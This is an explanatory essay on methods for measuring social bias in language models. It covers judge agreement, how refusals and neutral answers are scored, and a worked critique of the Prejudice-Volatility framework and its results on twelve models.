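To check a judge, researchers compare its codes with those of another judge or a person. Raw agreement can flatter both. If two judges each code "yes" at random 2% of the time, they will agree on 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96%, of answers by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

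kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A common minimum for human coders is 0.60.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean kappa of 0.118 between three language models used as judges. The judges, versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with 7 to 13 billion parameters, coded three models' answers to questions from simulated mental-health patients who differed in gender, race and writing style. They coded whether each answer recommended care at home, a visit to a clinician, or a resource such as a test or a specialist. On resources, Llama and OLMo agreed 97.58% of the time but had a kappa of 0.000, because nearly every code was "no".

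Such disagreement can reverse a finding. The researchers compared answers to patients who gave few details with answers to patients who gave many. OLMo's codes showed significantly more recommendations to see a clinician for patients who gave few details, while Qwen's codes for the same answers showed significantly fewer. Using either judge alone would have produced a statistically significant result. The differences by gender and race were not significant.

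The mean kappa of 0.118 is a poor guide to model judges in general. Llama coded almost every answer as recommending both home care and a visit, and every pair that included it had a kappa near zero. Where OLMo and Qwen could be compared, their kappas were 0.480 for home care and 0.375 for resources, below the usual minimum but well above chance. All three models are also small by current standards, and coding medical advice is a different task from spotting a stereotype.

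Newer and stronger judges also differ on stereotypes. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the same 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two named employees "lacked the stamina" after a double shift. Each judge decided whether the answer supported person A, person B or neither. GPT-5.4 coded almost equal shares for A (25.6%) and B (24.5%). Llama 3.1 8B coded 15.1% for A and 29.7% for B, a lean of nearly two to one that comes from the judge. If a test always listed women second, this judge could produce a gender bias on its own. When Ryu and colleagues added typos to about three words in ten, Llama changed 10.7% of its codes and GPT-5.4 changed 1.7%. Across the judges, most changes went from neutral to taking a side.

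Comparisons of judges with people give mixed results. In *AccessEval* (2025), three judges' scores for disability bias correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86. This is encouraging, but a correlation only shows that judges and humans rank answers similarly. A judge that rated every answer two points too high would have the same correlation. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that its judge differed from individual people about as much as they differed from one another. In *CoBia* (2025), two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.53, close to the 0.54 and 0.55 that human coders reached among themselves on a related measure. A third judge's kappa with the humans was only 0.10.

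A judge can be about as good as a person, but the only way to know whether a particular judge is that good is to check it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues recommend using several judges and reporting how much they agree. A sample coded by people is worth adding, because the judges can agree and all be wrong.

### Refusals and neutral answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about which of two people is the engineer. It gives a neutral answer 80 times, picks the man 18 times and picks the woman twice. A researcher who drops the neutral answers finds that 18 of the remaining 20, or 90%, favour the man. On a scale from −1 to +1, the score is (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.80. A researcher who counts neutral answers as fair and scores them zero gets (18 − 2) / 100 = 0.16, which is also correct but only a fifth as large.

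Comparing this model with two others shows what each method loses.

| Model | Neutral | Man | Woman | Score without neutral answers | Score with neutral as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly neutral | 80 | 18 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Never neutral | 0 | 58 | 42 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Almost always neutral | 98 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Counting neutral answers as zero gives the first two models the same score, as BBQ's score for ambiguous questions would. Dropping neutral answers gives the worst possible score to a model that named anyone only twice. The normalised formula for token probabilities has the same effect, because it discards every word that isn't on a list. Publishing the three counts is best, because a reader can calculate either score from them. If there is room for only one number, counting neutral answers as zero better describes what users will encounter, while dropping them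 better describes the association behind the answers.

A neutral answer deserves credit on an ambiguous question, but not on one whose text contains the answer. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, distinguished these cases when comparing 50 compressed versions of small models with the originals on BBQ. Twenty-six versions gave fewer biased answers, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, a version of SmolLM2 1.7B, biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points and unjustified "unknown" answers rose by 16.0. In one question, a Hispanic truck driver pays with an exclusive credit card and an African one with a food-assistance card. Asked who has the exclusive card, the original model chose the African driver, while the compressed one gave the less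 offensive but still wrong answer that it couldn't be determined.

Refusals need their own code. The coding model in the answer-format study put both "The text doesn't say" and "I can't help with that" under "unknown", although only the first answers the question. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks which treat refusals as fair create a false sense of fairness, since refusals can hide a skew. Refusing can also be a form of unequal treatment. If a model declined 30 of 100 requests for a reference letter when the applicant belonged to one group and 5 of 100 when the applicant belonged to another, dropping the refusals would remove the evidence of that difference.

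## Computing prejudice risk and volatility risk

Liu and colleagues calculate prejudice risk and volatility risk from the probability that the model's answers give each group in each context. Volatility risk measures something narrower than its name suggests.

### The stereotype score

The stereotype score compares the model's probability with the reference probability:

s(y | x, c) = p(y | x, c) / p*(y | x, c) − 1

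As before, x is the occupation, c the context and y the attribute, and p* is the reference probability. The score is 0 when the model matches the reference, positive when it favours the attribute and negative when it disfavours it. With a reference of 0.5, the score for women after "The nurse found that" is 0.88 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.76, and the score for men is 0.12 / 0.5 − 1 = −0.76. After "The nurse announced that", the model assigns men a probability of 0.97, so the scores are 0.94 for men and −0.94 for women.

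The lowest possible score is −1, for an attribute with zero probability. The highest depends on the reference probability. It is 1 / 0.5 − 1 = 1 for two genders and 1 / 0.2 − 1 = 4 for five races. When every group has the same reference probability, the scores in a context add up to zero, because any probability one group gains comes from the others. The scores for two genders are therefore equal and opposite.

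### From scores to risks

In each context, the framework keeps only the largest positive score. Liu and colleagues write this step as a function called J, the discrimination risk criterion:

J(s) = the largest score among the attributes, or 0 if none is positive

Three definitions then follow for each occupation. E stands for the expected value over contexts.

- Discrimination risk = E[J(s)]
- Prejudice risk = J(E[s])
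- Volatility risk = E[J(s)] − J(E[s])

To compute discrimination risk, the researcher finds the strongest stereotype score in each context and then averages these scores over the contexts. For prejudice risk, the researcher first averages each attribute's scores over the contexts and then takes the largest average. Opposite leanings can therefore cancel in prejudice risk but not in discrimination risk. Preventing this cancellation makes sense if a sentence that wrongly assumes a man does not make up for another that wrongly assumes a woman.

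If the two nurse sentences from Liu and colleagues have equal weight, the discrimination risk is the average of their strongest scores, 0.76 (for women) and 0.94 (for men), which is 0.85. The average score for men is (−0.76 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.09, so the prejudice risk is 0.09 and the volatility risk is the remaining 0.76. Averaging over the two sentences first would have missed the volatility risk, which is about nine tenths of the discrimination.

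The context weights can change how discrimination risk divides into prejudice risk and volatility risk, even when they don't change the total. The model in the earlier example gave male words a probability of 0.3 after "said that" and 0.7 after each of nine other verbs. Its strongest score is 0.4 in every context, so its discrimination risk is 0.4 under any weights. With the Wikipedia weights, where "said that" counts for 42%, the risk is mostly volatility, with prejudice risk at 0.064 and volatility risk at 0.336. Weighting each verb equally makes it mostly prejudice, with prejudice risk at 0.32 and volatility risk at 0.08.

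The researcher averages each risk over occupations to get a figure for the whole model, weighting the occupations either equally or by the number of people employed. In the employment figures that Liu and colleagues quote, cashiers make up 2% of workers and architects 0.1%. If a model had a discrimination risk of 0.2 for cashiers and 0.8 for architects, the average for the two jobs would be 0.50 with equal weights and 0.23 with employment weights.

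This last average is taken after J is applied, so opposite leanings in different jobs cannot cancel out. A model whose average score for men is −0.6 for nurses and +0.6 for engineers has an overall prejudice risk of 0.6. A model with +0.6 for both jobs has the same risk, as does one with the first model's scores reversed, which makes most nurses men and most engineers women. The overall figure measures how strongly a model links jobs with genders, and the average scores for each job show which gender it favours.

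### Two models with the same total

Liu and colleagues call the steady model from the first section M1 and the changeable one M2. M1 gives men 0.60 in every context, and M2 gives them 0.50, 0.35 and 0.65.

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for men | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, −0.3, 0.3 |
| Scores for women | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0.3, −0.3 |
| Strongest score in each context | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.3, 0.3 |
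| Discrimination risk | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average score for men | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prejudice risk | 0.2 | 0 |
| Volatility risk | 0 | 0.2 |

Both models have a total of 0.2, which is their average distance from 0.5 divided by the reference probability (0.1 / 0.5). *PVF note*, a short explanation of the framework's arithmetic, does this division for M1 and reports a deviation of 20%. On their slides, Liu and colleagues take a shortcut for M2 by subtracting one gender's probability from the other's, for example 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. With two genders and a reference of 0.5, this difference always equals the strongest score.

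These numbers describe how well a player can guess the gender of the word that the model will produce. A player who sees the whole sentence and picks the likelier gender each time will be right 60% of the time for either model. A player who knows only the occupation has to make the same guess in every context, and will be right 60% of the time for M1 but only 50% for M2. Seeing the sentence therefore improves accuracy by 10 percentage points for M2 and not at all for M1. Volatility risk is twice this improvement, or 0.2 for M2 and zero for M1.

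### Why volatility risk cannot be negative

A difference between two numbers can usually be negative. Liu and colleagues rule this out for volatility risk with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The absolute value, whose graph is a V, is convex. For any such function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average:

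E[J(s)] ≥ J(E[s])

The left side is discrimination risk and the right side is prejudice risk. With two genders and equal references, J is the absolute value of the score for men. In M2's second and third contexts, the scores are −0.3 and 0.3. The average of their absolute values is 0.3, while the absolute value of their average is 0.

There is also a direct proof for this J, which reveals more about volatility risk. Call the attribute with the highest average score the overall favourite. Its average score is the prejudice risk. In every context, the strongest score is at least as high as the favourite's score, because the favourite is one of the candidates. The average of the strongest scores therefore cannot be lower than the favourite's average score. Subtracting one from the other gives a second formula for volatility risk:

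Volatility risk = E[strongest score in the context − score of the overall favourite]

A context adds nothing to volatility risk if the attribute favoured overall is also the strongest in that context, and a positive amount otherwise. Volatility risk is therefore zero exactly when the same attribute comes first, or ties for first, in every context that counts.

The guarantee depends on J being convex. A regulator might prefer a simpler rule that assigns a context 1 if its strongest score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, but this rule is not convex. If the scores for men were 0.9, 0.9 and 0, two of the three contexts would be assigned 1 and total risk would be 0.67. The average score of 0.6 is above the threshold, so prejudice risk would be 1 and volatility risk would be −0.33, which has no sensible meaning.

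Liu and colleagues would also like to use the framework to measure factual knowledge, such as whether a model links *Pride and Prejudice* with Jane Austen. They suggest a concave criterion, whose graph curves the other way. This reverses the inequality, so the average performance over contexts is lower than the performance of the averaged answer. They attribute this gap to the model's confidence in what it knows and leave the details to future work.

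### Reference models

A few imaginary models show where the ends of the scale lie. The figures below are for two genders.

| Model | Behaviour | Discrimination risk | Prejudice risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Gives each gender 0.5 in every context | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotyped | Always gives one gender a probability of 1 for a given occupation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Randomly stereotyped | Gives one gender a probability of 1, but a coin toss picks the gender anew in each context | 1 | 0 | 1 |
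| Randomly initialised | Gives men a random share between 0 and 1 in each context, with every value equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The appendix to the NeurIPS version misprints the stereotyped model's components as 0 for prejudice risk and 1 for volatility risk. The main results table correctly lists 1 for prejudice risk and 0 for volatility risk. If a model gives every doctor a score of 1 for "male", the average is also 1, so all the risk is prejudice risk.

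The randomly initialised model, meant to represent a network before training, is unrealistic. An untrained network usually gives all tokens roughly the same probability. Since the two gender lists have 40 words each, each gender would get about half, and the network would score close to the fair model. The 0.5 is better read as the score of a model whose gender probabilities are arbitrary.

### Only changes of direction count

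With two genders and equal references, the definitions reduce to absolute values. If s is the score for men, then:

- Discrimination risk = E|s|
- Prejudice risk = |E[s]|
- Volatility risk = E|s| − |E[s]|

If s is positive in every context, the absolute value changes nothing and the two averages are identical. The same is true if s is negative in every context. Volatility risk is therefore zero unless the favoured gender changes from one context to another, however much the strength of the preference varies. Compare two models in three equally weighted contexts:

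| Probability for men | Discrimination risk | Prejudice risk | Volatility risk | Context variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.107 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Context variance is the ordinary variance of the scores. It is 16 times as large for the first model, whose predictions range from an almost even split to near certainty that the person is a man. Yet only the second model has any volatility risk, even though its predictions stay within 0.05 of an even split.

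The size of volatility risk has an equally simple rule. In a context that goes against the overall lean, the strongest score is |s| and the overall favourite's score is −|s|, so the gap between them is 2|s|. Volatility risk is the weighted sum of these gaps:

Volatility risk = 2 × (sum of weight × |s| over the contexts that go against the overall lean)

For the nurse, the overall lean is slightly towards men, and "found that" leans the other way. Multiplying its score of 0.76 by its weight of one half, then doubling the result, gives a volatility risk of 0.76. The formula leaves out contexts that agree with the overall lean. If "announced that" had given men 0.99 instead of 0.97, volatility risk would still have been 0.76, even though the results for the two sentences would have differed more.

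Volatility risk is the right measure of how much discrimination disappears when someone averages over contexts, because only opposite leanings can cancel. But it is a poor measure of whether a model behaves consistently. An employer would want to know that changing a verb can move a model from 55% to 95% male, yet volatility risk would be zero because both figures lean male. *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?* (Yang, 2025), a later work by one of the framework's developers, uses a different decomposition based on ordinary variance, which does reflect such differences in strength.

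The reference probability also determines what counts as a change of direction. With the workforce share as the reference for nurses, 0.878 for women and 0.122 for men, the two nurse sentences give very different results:

| | Equal reference | Workforce reference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest score after "found that" | 0.76 (women) | 0.002 (women) |
| Strongest score after "announced that" | 0.94 (men) | 6.95 (men) |
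| Discrimination risk | 0.85 | 3.48 |
| Prejudice risk | 0.09 | 3.47 |
| Volatility risk | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Both columns have the same probabilities, but the risk changes from mostly volatility to almost entirely prejudice. The first sentence matches the workforce almost exactly, so it leans only slightly in the opposite direction from the second.

The scores are also much larger, because dividing by a small reference probability magnifies any excess. A model that made every nurse a man would score 1 / 0.122 − 1 = 7.2, while one that made every nurse a woman would score 1 / 0.878 − 1 = 0.14. The absolute-value formulas no longer apply, because the two genders' scores are not equal and opposite. Liu and colleagues use equal references in their experiments, which avoids this problem. Plain differences between probabilities would probably work better for anyone adapting the framework to workforce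 shares.

### How a strong lean reduces volatility risk

Real models have many contexts, and their scores often cluster around an average. Suppose that a model's scores for one occupation follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of μ towards the favoured gender and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of σ. The definition then gives:

Volatility risk = 2 × [σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ)]

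Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. In the next table, the standard deviation stays at 0.2 and only the average changes.

| Average score | Contexts that favour the other gender | Discrimination risk | Prejudice risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 0.233 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
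| 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.403 | 0.4 | 0.003 |

The model is equally sensitive to context in all three rows. Volatility risk falls by about 98% from the first row to the last because few contexts in the last row produce scores on the opposite side of zero from the average. These figures are calculations from the definition rather than measurements. Real scores lie between −1 and 1, so the bell curve is a reasonable approximation only when the average is well away from those limits.

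Comparing the volatility risk of two versions of a model can therefore mislead. If further training reduced the average score from 0.4 to 0.2 without changing the standard deviation, volatility risk would rise about tenfold, even though the model's answers would vary between contexts exactly as much as before. A researcher who wanted to claim that training had made the model more erratic would have to show that the spread of the scores had grown.

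Discrimination risk for two genders cannot exceed 1, so volatility risk cannot exceed 1 minus prejudice risk. A model with a prejudice risk of 0.9 therefore has a volatility risk of at most 0.1. Likewise, within a model, if the spread is similar for every occupation, most of the overall volatility risk will come from occupations with an average near an even split, and strongly stereotyped occupations will add almost nothing.

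### More than two groups

J keeps the strongest stereotype in a context and discards the rest. Liu and colleagues present it as one member of a family of criteria, which differ in a whole number k:

J_k(s) = (sum of s⁺(y)^k over the attributes y)^(1/k)

The symbol s⁺ means the score if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For k = 1, the criterion adds up the positive scores. For k = 2, it takes the square root of the sum of their squares. As k grows, the largest score increasingly dominates, and at infinity (the infinity norm) only the largest score counts. All of these criteria are convex, so volatility risk is never negative.

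With two genders, the choice makes no difference. At most one score is positive, and raising a single number to the power k and then taking the k-th root returns the same number. With five races and a reference of 0.2, it can reverse a ranking:

| Probabilities for the five groups | k = 1 | k = 2 | Largest score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
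| 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first model does worst if only the largest score counts, and the second does worst if all positive scores count. The third model never mentions one of the groups, yet it does best under the framework's criterion because the missing probability is spread over the four other groups and none of them gains much. This is a serious weakness in a measure of racial discrimination, because erasing a group is one of the harms researchers want to detect. With k = 1, never mentioning a group counts as much as doubling another group's share, since each moves 0.2 of the probability.

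Liu and colleagues interpret k as a degree of risk aversion and set it to infinity because they hold that no stereotyping of any group is acceptable. That principle seems to fit k = 1 better, since with k at infinity only the largest score counts and smaller stereotypes don't affect the result.

The choice also affects volatility risk. Suppose a model gives the five groups probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 in one context, and 0.50, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 in another. The first group has the highest probability in both, with a score of 1.5, so volatility risk is zero under the framework. But the second group's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and the fifth group's rises by the same amount. With k = 1, discrimination risk is 2.0, prejudice risk is 1.5 and volatility risk is 0.5.

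### Two formulas and the scale of the race scores

The first version of the framework calculated the stereotype score differently, by projection. One can picture a model's probabilities as a point in space, with the fair model at the centre and one corner for each attribute, where that attribute has all the probability. The score is how far the model has moved from the centre towards a corner, as a fraction of the whole distance. For equal references, with |Y| as the number of attributes, this comes to:

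Projection score = (p − 1/|Y|) / (1 − 1/|Y|)

The later formula, p/p* − 1, equals |Y| × p − 1 when the references are equal. Multiplying the top and bottom of the projection score by |Y| gives (|Y| × p − 1) / (|Y| − 1), so the later score is |Y| − 1 times the projection score. The two scores are therefore the same for two genders, but for five races the later score is four times the projection score. For example, a model that gives "white" a probability of 0.6 has a projection score of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and a later score of 0.6 / 0.2 − 1 = 2.

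The published race results fit the earlier formula. In them, the stereotyped reference model has a discrimination risk of 1 (printed as 1000, in thousandths), and all the real models have lower risks. Under the later formula, a model that always put all its probability on one race would have a risk of 4.

A reader who applies the wrong formula will badly misjudge a model. The highest race score in the published results is 0.933. Under the projection formula, the most probable race in each context gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.933, or about 95% of the probability on average. Under the later formula, it would get only 0.2 × 1.933, or about 39%.

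Switching formulas multiplies every race risk by the same factor, so it changes neither the ranking of models on race nor the proportion of their risk that comes from volatility. It does change comparisons between topics, because projection scores run up to 1 for both gender and race, while the later formula allows race scores four times as high. Even on the common scale, a score of 0.5 means an average probability of 60% for the favourite race but 75% for the favourite gender.

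## What the framework found in twelve models

Liu and colleagues applied the framework to twelve models released between 2018 and 2023. The largest, OPT-IML, has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but eight of the twelve have fewer than 250 million. The models are old and mostly tiny by 2026 standards, but their scores still matter because the researchers drew general conclusions from them about model size, human feedback and well-paid jobs.

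### Gender scores

The table gives the gender scores from the first version of the framework. A total of 0 means the model splits the probability evenly between genders in every context, and 1 means it always gives one gender all the probability.

| Model | Parameters | Total risk | Prejudice | Volatility | Volatility as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 220 million | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
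| XLNet | 117 million | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.017 | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.527 | 0.507 | 0.020 | 3.9% |
| distilBERT | 67 million | 0.508 | 0.491 | 0.016 | 3.2% |
| OPT-IML | 30 billion | 0.505 | 0.487 | 0.018 | 3.5% |
| BART | 139 million | 0.485 | 0.468 | 0.017 | 3.5% |
| Baichuan | 13 billion | 0.483 | 0.470 | 0.013 | 2.8% |
| ChatGLM2 | 6 billion | 0.479 | 0.450 | 0.029 | 6.0% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.036 | 8.0% |
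| GPT-2 | 137 million | 0.416 | 0.396 | 0.020 | 4.8% |
| ALBERT | 11.8 million | 0.329 | 0.253 | 0.076 | 23.0% |
| BERT | 110 million | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.003 | 1.0% |

Adding 1 to the total and halving the result gives the average probability of the more likely gender. This is about 94% for T5 and 65% for BERT, so even BERT, the least biased model, is well above an even 50%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that prejudice causes most of the discrimination, and their data support this. Volatility is at most 8% of the total in every model except ALBERT. But the test mostly varies the reporting verb, and more diverse contexts could produce much more volatility in the same models.

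BERT's low volatility is surprising because the researchers used BERT to illustrate inconsistency, citing its switch to a female stylist after "confirmed that". Volatility risk is twice the weighted strength of the contexts that go against the overall lean, so in BERT that strength is only about 0.0015. If each of those contexts split 55 to 45, a score of 0.1, they would make up 1.5% of the weighted contexts. Reversals like the stylist's must therefore be rare, slight, or limited to uncommon verbs. "Confirmed that" is not among the ten most frequent templates.

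The same calculation gives a very different result for ALBERT, whose contrary contexts make up about one context in nine if they lean as strongly as its average context.

Llama 2's total score rose from 0.527 in the paper's first version to 0.708 in the NeurIPS version, which raises the average probability of the more likely gender from 76% to 85%. Llama 2 stays in third place, but its score changed by 0.181, more than the gap of 0.111 between third and tenth place in the table, so small differences in the middle of the ranking mean very little.

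The first version of the paper lists more than 200 occupations, while a later version lists 120. A different list should probably change every average at least slightly, yet all twelve race scores are the same in both versions to the last printed digit, and the gender totals for T5, ALBERT and BERT match to three decimals. Either the researchers did not recalculate these scores for the new list, or the first version printed a longer list than the one they had used.

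### Race and other topics

A model's total gender score is a poor predictor of its total race score. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.37, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. With twelve models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

| Model | Gender total | Race total | Race volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.734 | 0.933 | 0.021 |
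| Llama 2 (first version) | 0.527 | 0.931 | 0.0002 |
| RoBERTa | 0.454 | 0.789 | 0.034 |
| BERT | 0.305 | 0.617 | 0.006 |
| OPT-IML | 0.505 | 0.423 | 0.021 |
| BART | 0.485 | 0.418 | 0.121 |

BERT has the lowest total gender risk but the fifth-highest total race risk. OPT-IML and BART rank in the middle on gender but have the two lowest totals on race. Volatility makes up 29% of BART's race risk, the largest share for any model on either topic.

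Llama 2's race result is extreme. For a given job, it put an average of about 94% of the probability on one race, and that race almost never changed with the context. This could reflect a very rigid stereotype, or it could be a reaction to odd sentences such as "The nurse, who took place, is", after which a model might put most of the probability on one common word. Replacing the nurse with an object would help to tell these explanations apart. If "The door, who took place, is" gave nearly the same probabilities, the score would have little to do with nurses or race.

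The NeurIPS version also covers religion, disability and Chinese. On any topic with more than two groups, a model can score low and still leave one group out entirely.

### The lean towards men

Liu and colleagues report that every model except ALBERT leaned towards men on average, while ALBERT leaned slightly towards women. Most models associated the great majority of occupations with men. The notable exceptions were nurse, stylist and dietitian.

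The lean toward men is large and consistent enough to be real, but it may not be mainly about occupations. A model trained on text that mentions more men than women may prefer "he" after almost any subject. If a model gives male words a 75% probability after "The person said that" and 80% after "The engineer said that", the framework gives the engineer a score of 0.6, but 0.5 of that reflects the model's general preference for male words and only 0.1 comes from the job. T5 looks like an extreme case of this general preference. It strongly favours men across occupations, and its preferred gender for a given job rarely changes with the verb.

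Both kinds of lean can do harm, since a model that writes everyone as "he" leaves women out. A baseline with a neutral noun would distinguish them. The results for nurse, stylist and dietitian show that occupation has some influence, because a general preference for "he" would have pushed all three toward "he".

### Pay and the share of women in a job

The researchers also asked which occupations receive the most biased predictions. They fitted straight lines relating an occupation's gender discrimination risk to one social factor at a time: years of education, the share of women among employees, pay, or how often the occupation's name appears in Wikipedia. They fitted each line twice, once weighting all occupations equally and once weighting them by the number of people employed.

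Risk was higher in occupations with fewer women, rose slightly with word frequency, and had almost no relation to education. The result for income is less clear. The first version describes a positive link after weighting by employment, but a few lines later calls the link with education and income negligible. In their slides, Liu and colleagues present only the weighted result and conclude that models are more likely to show gender bias towards higher-income groups. Large occupations dominate that calculation, with drivers (2.9% of employment) counting 29 times as much as architects (0.1%).

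We would expect this link with the share of women if a model leans towards men in general and also roughly reflects who does which job. The next table compares two imaginary models. In both, the probability for men falls by 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of women in the occupation, but only the first model leans towards men in general.

| Women in the occupation | General lean: probability for men | Risk | No general lean: probability for men | Risk |
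|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 0.70 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.30 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.40 |

The first model's risk falls to zero when the workforce is 80% women and then rises slightly, so a straight line through its scores would slope downwards. The second model is just as sensitive to the workforce, but its risk is equally high at both ends of the range, so the line would be flat. The reported link therefore combines the general lean towards men with some knowledge of the workforce.

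Pay may have no separate effect. Better-paid occupations in the United States tend to employ fewer women, so a model that responded only to the share of women could still produce a correlation with pay. A regression that included both factors would show whether pay matters among jobs with similar shares of women. Until someone runs it, "higher-income professions face greater discrimination" describes a correlation and is weak evidence that models treat well-paid work differently.

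### Toxic posts, larger models and human feedback

Three further experiments compared related models. The third concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer.

| Change | Models compared | Prejudice risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on toxic posts | Llama 2 before and after | Rose | Fell |
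| Larger size | Seven models of the GPT family, 137 million to 20 billion parameters | Rose | Fell |
| Human-feedback training | Llama 2 base and chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Fell | Rose |

For the first experiment, the researchers combined existing collections of harmful speech from social media and trained Llama 2 on them for two passes. Such material plausibly strengthens stereotypes, but the training also changed the style of the model's most recent training text from a broad mixture to short posts. Training another copy on harmless posts of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from the toxicity.

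The size experiment used four versions of GPT-2, two of GPT-Neo and one of GPT-NeoX. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit, learning the biases in their data too closely. However, GPT-2 was trained on different data from the other two families, which include the two largest models. The four GPT-2 models are the fairest comparison because they differ in size but share their training data.

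The main table shows no simple relationship between a model's size and its total. T5 and XLNet, which are both small, have the two highest totals. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with about 40% fewer parameters, has a total of 0.508, compared with 0.305 for BERT. Size may still matter within a model family, but other differences between models can easily outweigh it.

The human-feedback experiment has the best design of the three because it repeats the same comparison at three model sizes. But Llama 2's chat versions also received supervised training on example conversations, so the whole change cannot be attributed to human feedback. The experiment also prompts chat models with an unfinished sentence, and the total probability of gendered words after it may be too low for their ratio to be reliable. Publishing that total for both versions would show whether this happened.

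Liu and colleagues report that total discrimination risk fell after human-feedback training even though volatility rose, so prejudice must have fallen by more than volatility rose. The drop in prejudice is more important than the rise in volatility.

It may also be wrong, because prejudice and volatility moved in opposite directions in all three experiments, and the definition would produce that pattern even if the spread of scores stayed the same. A change in the average lean can by itself move volatility risk the opposite way.

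Across the twelve models, those with higher prejudice generally have lower volatility, with a rank correlation of −0.47, or −0.72 without BERT. BERT is an exception because its volatility is very low even though its modest prejudice would allow much more, so its leanings do seem steady in these contexts.

Yang's *Interpretation of the Math Terms in Prejudice Volatility Framework* describes volatility risk as capturing "variation rather than variance". This distinction is easy to miss when a slide reports that volatility rose. To tell whether a model has become more sensitive to context, a researcher needs its probability for each occupation in each template, before and after the change. The ordinary variance for each occupation would then show whether the scores had spread out.

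That comparison needs one further check, because the same change in odds shifts a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If a change of verb doubles the odds that a model chooses a man, a probability of 50% rises to 67%, but a probability of 90% rises only to 95%. A researcher should therefore also compare the spread of the log odds (the logarithm of the male probability divided by the female one). If both measures of spread rose after human-feedback training, the claim of greater inconsistency would be convincing. If neither did, the higher volatility risk would only reflect a weaker average lean.

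### Is volatility fat-tailed?

Liu and colleagues found that prejudice risk roughly follows a bell curve across occupations. They describe volatility risk as fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. In their slides, they conclude that volatility risk is hard to predict and needs monitoring. In the first version of the paper, they also suggest that it departs from the law of large numbers, by which the average of a growing sample settles near the true average.

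The stronger claim is wrong for this measure. Volatility risk for gender always lies between 0 and 1, and the law of large numbers holds for independent draws of any bounded quantity. The average will therefore converge even if a few occupations have much higher volatility than the rest.

A lopsided distribution is much more believable, and the definition alone can produce one. Suppose that the average scores of 120 occupations follow a bell curve centred on 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that every occupation is equally sensitive to context, with scores that vary between contexts by a standard deviation of 0.15. Under the normal approximation, an occupation with an average of 0.4 has a volatility risk of about 0.0004. About seven of the 120 have averages within 0.1 of zero, and their volatility risk is above 0.045, more than a hundred times as high.

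A tester can therefore use the prejudice scores to identify the occupations likely to have high volatility. In a model that leans towards men, these will often be jobs that employ many women.

A sample of 120 occupations is too small to establish the shape of the tail. The top 5% consists of six occupations, and the top 1% of about one. The Hill estimator, a common measure of how heavy a tail is, uses only the largest values. When it uses the top twelve occupations, its standard error is about 29% of the estimate, even if the occupations are independent. They are not, because the list includes "ceo", "cfo" and "coo". The researchers drew the volatility curves by interpolating between the calculated values, so the smooth tails in their plots contain less information than they appear to.

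### Changing the source of the contexts

The NeurIPS version repeats the gender test with templates from other kinds of text, which is the most useful check in the paper. Llama 2's total is 0.708 with Wikipedia contexts, where the likelier gender gets an average probability of 85%, but 0.321 with textbook contexts, where it gets 66%. The textbook total would put Llama 2 between ALBERT and BERT, at the bottom of the Wikipedia ranking.

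GPT-2 scores well below Llama 2 on Wikipedia contexts but above it on all four other sources, so a company choosing between them would reach opposite conclusions depending on the source it used. The paper's claim that the ranking is stable holds for the models at the top and bottom, but not for this pair.

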